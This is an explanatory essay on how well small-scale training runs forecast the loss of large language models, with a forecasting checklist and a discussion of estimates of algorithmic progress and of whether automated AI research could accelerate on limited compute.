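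Marin's largest run so far, with 535 billion parameters and 23 billion active, shows how changes during training can make such a test hard to interpret. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) pointed to a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark, based on runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena, the non-profit that employs Marin's full-time engineers, called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. Only a worse score than forecast would therefore count against it. If the model does better, the score won't show whether the improvements or an error in the scaling law made the difference.

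*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) lists two changes to the data mixture and two extensions of the input length, from about 4,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 65,000, before the run ended on 5 November 2026. Comparing the forecast with the loss just before the first change would not be a fair test of the forecast either, because the learning rate was falling throughout the run and had not yet reached its final value. A developer who plans such changes could make them in the proxy runs at the same fractions of training, so that the forecast includes their effect.

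### How good an error of 0.2% is

The Delphi forecast's error of 0.2% is about 0.004 for a model with a loss near 2. Qiu and colleagues found that identical runs of much smaller models vary by about 0.1%, so the error is perhaps twice the random variation. No forecast can reliably do much better than that. Marin released runs with several seeds at the held-out budgets, so the error can be compared directly with the variation at Delphi's own scale.

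An error of 0.2% is excellent compared with the errors of two very simple forecasts. With the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the loss would be 3.19 at 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, 2.42 at 3 × 10^20 and 2.03 at 10^23. A straight line through the first two points on logarithmic axes gives 1.71 for the third, which is 16% too low. Assuming no improvement beyond 3 × 10^20 FLOPs gives a figure 19% too high.

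Real runs show a similar failure over a much shorter distance. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from a company developing coding agents, gives losses in bits per byte for models trained with 10^21 to 10^24 FLOPs. A straight line fitted to the three smaller models misses the largest one:

| Held-out text | 10^21 | 10^22 | 10^23 | Straight-line forecast for 10^24 | Actual loss at 10^24 | Error |
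|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 0.246 | 0.222 | 0.202 | 0.183 | 0.194 | 5.8% too low |
| Research papers | 0.527 | 0.463 | 0.407 | 0.358 | 0.383 | 6.6% too low |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.890 | 0.770 | 0.647 | 0.554 | 0.587 | 5.6% too low |

Adding an irreducible loss to the formula barely helps. The curve then passes exactly through the results at the three smaller budgets for code and for research papers, but its forecasts for the largest budget are still 4.5% and 6.5% too low, respectively. This may be because the largest run differed from the others in tuning or in its ratio of tokens to parameters.

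Ranking rival methods requires more accurate forecasts than predicting the loss of one method, because the differences between methods can be small. In the optimizer study by Wen and colleagues, Muon's loss was 0.4% to 1.8% below AdamW's. If a developer forecasts two methods separately, each with an independent typical error of 0.2%, the typical error in the difference is about 0.28%. The forecasts would then rank two methods with a true gap of 0.4% correctly about 92% of the time. With typical errors of 1%, like the limit Hall gives for the mixture-of-experts run, they would do so only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, forecasts made from the same data with the same formula tend to err in the same direction, and the shared error cancels in a comparison, so rankings can be more reliable than these figures suggest.

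With the same Chinchilla constants, a 0.2% difference in loss at 10^23 FLOPs corresponds to a difference of about 11% in compute, and a 1% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a factor of 1.7. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough to show that a run is on course but too rough to show whether a new method saves a tenth of the compute budget.

Delphi's result is also a single sample. If forecasts like this typically missed by 1%, about one in six would still land within 0.2%. The mixture-of-experts run is a second test, but it used a different architecture and its forecast matched less closely. Measuring the method's typical error will require more developers to publish forecasts in advance, including ones that turn out to be wrong.

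### A checklist, with warning signs

A useful preregistration states the expected loss and a range around it, the validation text, the rule for counting parameters, and which changes to the run would invalidate the forecast. The checks below start with the ones that need no new training.

| Check | New training | Warning sign | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plot residuals against size, tokens and their ratio | None | Long stretches above or below zero | Missing term in the formula |
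| Drop the smallest sizes one at a time | None | The forecast keeps moving the same way | Miscounted parameters, or poor warmup or batch size in small models |
| Refit on separate halves of the tuning search | None | The two forecasts disagree | Too few configurations |
| Fix E at several plausible values | None | Two methods change places | Extrapolation too long for the data |
| Compare the best trials with the expected distribution | None | No match, or the best trial lies at the edge of a range | The search missed the best settings |
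| Repeat a few runs with new seeds | A few small runs | Residuals several times larger than the variation between seeds | Uneven tuning, or a wrong formula |
| Train one proxy for many more steps | One long run | Loss spikes or growing attention scores | Instability that short runs miss |
| Predict a held-out larger size | One to three larger runs | Loss above the forecast | A law that is too steep, or settings that transfer badly |
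| The same test | The same runs | Loss below the forecast | Under-tuned large proxies, or E set too high |
| Publish a forecast with a range | Only the target run | Loss outside the range | A fault in the law, the settings or the run itself |

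## What small-scale comparisons imply for estimates of AI progress

Forecasters use comparisons between methods to estimate algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given performance. If reaching a certain loss took 10^23 FLOPs last year and takes 2.5 × 10^22 this year, algorithmic progress was 4× a year. This gain multiplies with growth in training compute, so if a developer also triples its compute that year, matching its new model with last year's methods would take 12 times the compute it used last year.

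Researchers estimate the rate of algorithmic progress in two ways. They can train small models with old and new methods, measure each speedup and multiply the results. Or they can collect released models and work out how much less compute the later ones needed to reach the same benchmark scores.

### How weak baselines compound

Suppose a developer adopts three improvements in a year, each reported as a 1.4× speedup. Together they appear to give 1.4³ ≈ 2.7×. If the baselines were under-tuned and each improvement is really worth 1.1×, the total is only 1.3×. The values 1.4× and 1.1× are the ones in dispute for large models in the optimizer studies. Over five years, with three such improvements a year, the first estimate grows to 156× and the second to 4.2×.

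Multiplying speedups can also count one tuning error several times. If all three comparisons used a baseline with the same badly chosen learning rate, fixing that rate would give a single gain of about 1.27×, but the product of the three speedups would include that gain three times.

Gains from different changes may overlap even when each is measured correctly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this with ablations, experiments that add or remove one part of a method at a time. They measured how much compute a small transformer needed to reach a fixed validation loss. Changes to the activation function and the encoding of word positions helped a little, and common learning-rate schedules hardly differed. Normalization and the choice of optimizer mattered more, but each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

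The team also compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

### When the gain depends on scale

An earlier study of hundreds of published language models estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only 7.9× with small models. Multiplying this by published estimates of 2× for mixture-of-experts models, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens gave about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

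They then trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. According to the fitted curves, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. With the irreducible loss fixed at 1.9 for both, the fits were

transformer: L − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 ∝ C^(−0.067)

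To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), so the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The efficiency multiplier for switching from LSTMs to transformers thus depends on the compute or loss at which the two are compared.

The measured rate of progress depends on the model chosen as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so the rate of progress measured against ordinary transformers is zero.

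Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, gave a much larger total:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

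The second row is calculated from the 2022 Chinchilla constants and assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022. The team treated the remaining changes as independent of scale because a transformer without most of the post-2017 improvements had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. If that difference is real, though, it would add a factor of about 1.7 over a 100,000-fold increase in compute.

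The 3,360× total is very uncertain because it is an extrapolation to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, more than 10,000 times the compute of any run in the experiment. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two changes that depend on scale still accounted for most of the total.

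Tuning is another weak point. Gundlach and colleagues chose learning rates from eight candidates per model size, in trials that used only 5% of the compute-optimal number of tokens, and took most other settings from earlier work. Because the best learning rate falls as training gets longer, they may have chosen rates that were too high, possibly by different amounts for the two architectures. If the LSTM was tuned less well, the comparison overstates the transformer's advantage. They acknowledge that they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas developers have spent years learning to scale transformers.

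Two checks support the comparison. The transformer's exponent falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, and two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is more secure than any estimate of how large that advantage was in 2023.

### Estimates from released models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, trained no models. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same tests. They then assumed that

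capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount by which extra compute raises capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each a set of four models built with one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

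e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The estimate is very sensitive to k. It is 4× a year with the value from Llama 2 (0.20) and 20× a year with the value from Llama 3.1 (0.12). Across the three families, the uncertainty ranges run from 1× to 50×. The method also assumes k never changes, which rules out the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found. Ho and colleagues recognize that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10^25 FLOPs than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this.

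Other methods of estimating progress from released models give different rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and finds that the compute needed fell by 16× to 60× a year. That figure includes gains from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and measures how fast others can catch up with existing capabilities. Catching up can be easier than reaching a capability first, partly because developers can train on the outputs of stronger models.

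Released models also differ in their training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of the measured gains. Newer models are trained on text chosen for the tasks that people test, so the older Llama 2 may still contain more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, which benchmarks don't cover. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their 3,360× figure excludes gains from better data.

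Developers can use their own records to estimate progress. Anthropic's pretraining losses over time were published in a December 2026 account, in which Kaplan, now the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs. The published losses come from full-sized models, but a loss curve alone does not separate the effects of better algorithms, better data and more compute. In OpenAI's figures, for example, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, according to Cotra and Denain. To divide such a drop between causes, a developer has to estimate how the older recipe would have done with more compute, which usually means extrapolating a scaling law.

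| | Gundlach and colleagues | Ho and colleagues | Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Small models trained for the comparison | Benchmark scores of released models | Losses of Anthropic's own models |
| Result | 3,360× from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1× a year | About 6× a year | Algorithms drove most recent growth |
| Dependence on proxy experiments | Nearly complete | None | None for the losses themselves |

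### Whether small experiments are enough for fast progress

Forecasters use these estimates to debate what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Some expect a software intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly finds better algorithms for the next without needing much more hardware. Others expect a shortage of compute to slow the process. Compute could be a limit because researchers need it both to discover improvements and to train models large enough to benefit from them.

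Companies already spend far more on development than on final training runs, as Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate:

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

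The rest paid for experiments, but also for generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Experiments probably use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the shares of FLOPs would differ from these shares of spending. The figures also do not show how large the experiments were. OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion could have paid for nine more runs, each as expensive as all its final runs together, or for 900 at a hundredth of that price. Only the nine large runs would suggest that researchers need large experiments.

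Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, argues that much of the measured progress came from scaling up a few inventions, so existing forecasts give too much credit to research effort. If training compute stopped growing, automated researchers would not get that part of the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. A sudden leap in algorithms would then add little capability until developers had more compute.

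Gundlach and colleagues add that discovering improvements may also require scale, because an important improvement could look modest in a small model or even make it worse. Conversely, the Epoch AI essay cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. The argument that discovery needs scale depends on small experiments being unreliable for picking the improvements that matter most at large scale.

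The LSTM comparison supports the first limit better than the second. The transformer was already 7.9 times more efficient at about 10^15 FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the compute of the 100-million-parameter proxy in the opening worked example. A small experiment would have shown that the transformer was better, but understated by how much. The Kaplan rule is a better example of small runs misleading researchers, although small models also gave the right answer once tuning and counting improved.

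**The case for fast progress on limited compute.** Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that gains which grow with scale make an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small. His argument depends on how companies measure progress. He guesses that they compare each new model with the previous year's methods, as in this example with invented numbers:

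1. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026.
2. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the new model, so the apparent gain is about 3.3×.
3. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company trains a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOPs.
4. The 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOPs to match that smaller model, so the gain at constant compute is 2.5×.

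The correction is modest because both sets of methods include older inventions such as the transformer, and compute grew only threefold between them. Even if the new methods' advantage grew with compute as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, tripling the compute would inflate the gain by only about 1.5×. A thousandfold increase in compute would inflate it by about 15× at the same rate, so estimates that span a decade need a much larger correction.

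Davidson's argument requires that a gain measured at one year's scale roughly holds at the next year's scale, which is a few times larger. It does not require very small experiments to be reliable, because his scenario keeps training compute at its current level. The stronger claim, that researchers could make fast progress using only small experiments, requires the ranking of methods to be the same for tiny models as for the largest ones.

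The best technical support for that premise is in *Small-Scale Experiments*, which attributes many past failures of transfer to poor tuning. It recommends studying a design thoroughly in small models and then scaling it up with simple rules. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single GPU, so automated researchers could run enormous numbers of such tests. But the team tested its scaling laws only up to 268 million parameters. It also limits its advice to research that changes the model while the data stay fixed, and expects research on data to need other techniques.

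That restriction matters if Millidge is right that data is the main source of progress. Small models are less reliable for choosing data, with a success rate of roughly 80% in DataDecide, so data improvements would be harder to discover without larger runs. But the Epoch AI essay points out that gains from better data may depend less on training compute, so automated researchers might benefit from them without larger final runs. Ho still leans towards a strong compute limit, but does not think it rules out an explosion.

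Anthropic's record also leaves open how much AI progress depends on compute. Its frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs suggest that capabilities can grow without ever-larger final training runs. But Anthropic's Jared Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which fits the view that finding improvements takes many experiments or large ones.

Davidson asks companies to publish the comparison in his example, which trains new methods at the old scale. Several years of such results would show how much of each gain came from extra compute. Testing the premise about discovery would take a different experiment. One team would choose improvements using only small models, while another could also use large ones, and each would then train a full-sized model with the same amount of compute. The Delphi forecast was accurate, but it tested how a settled recipe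 scales, not whether small runs can pick the best new ideas.
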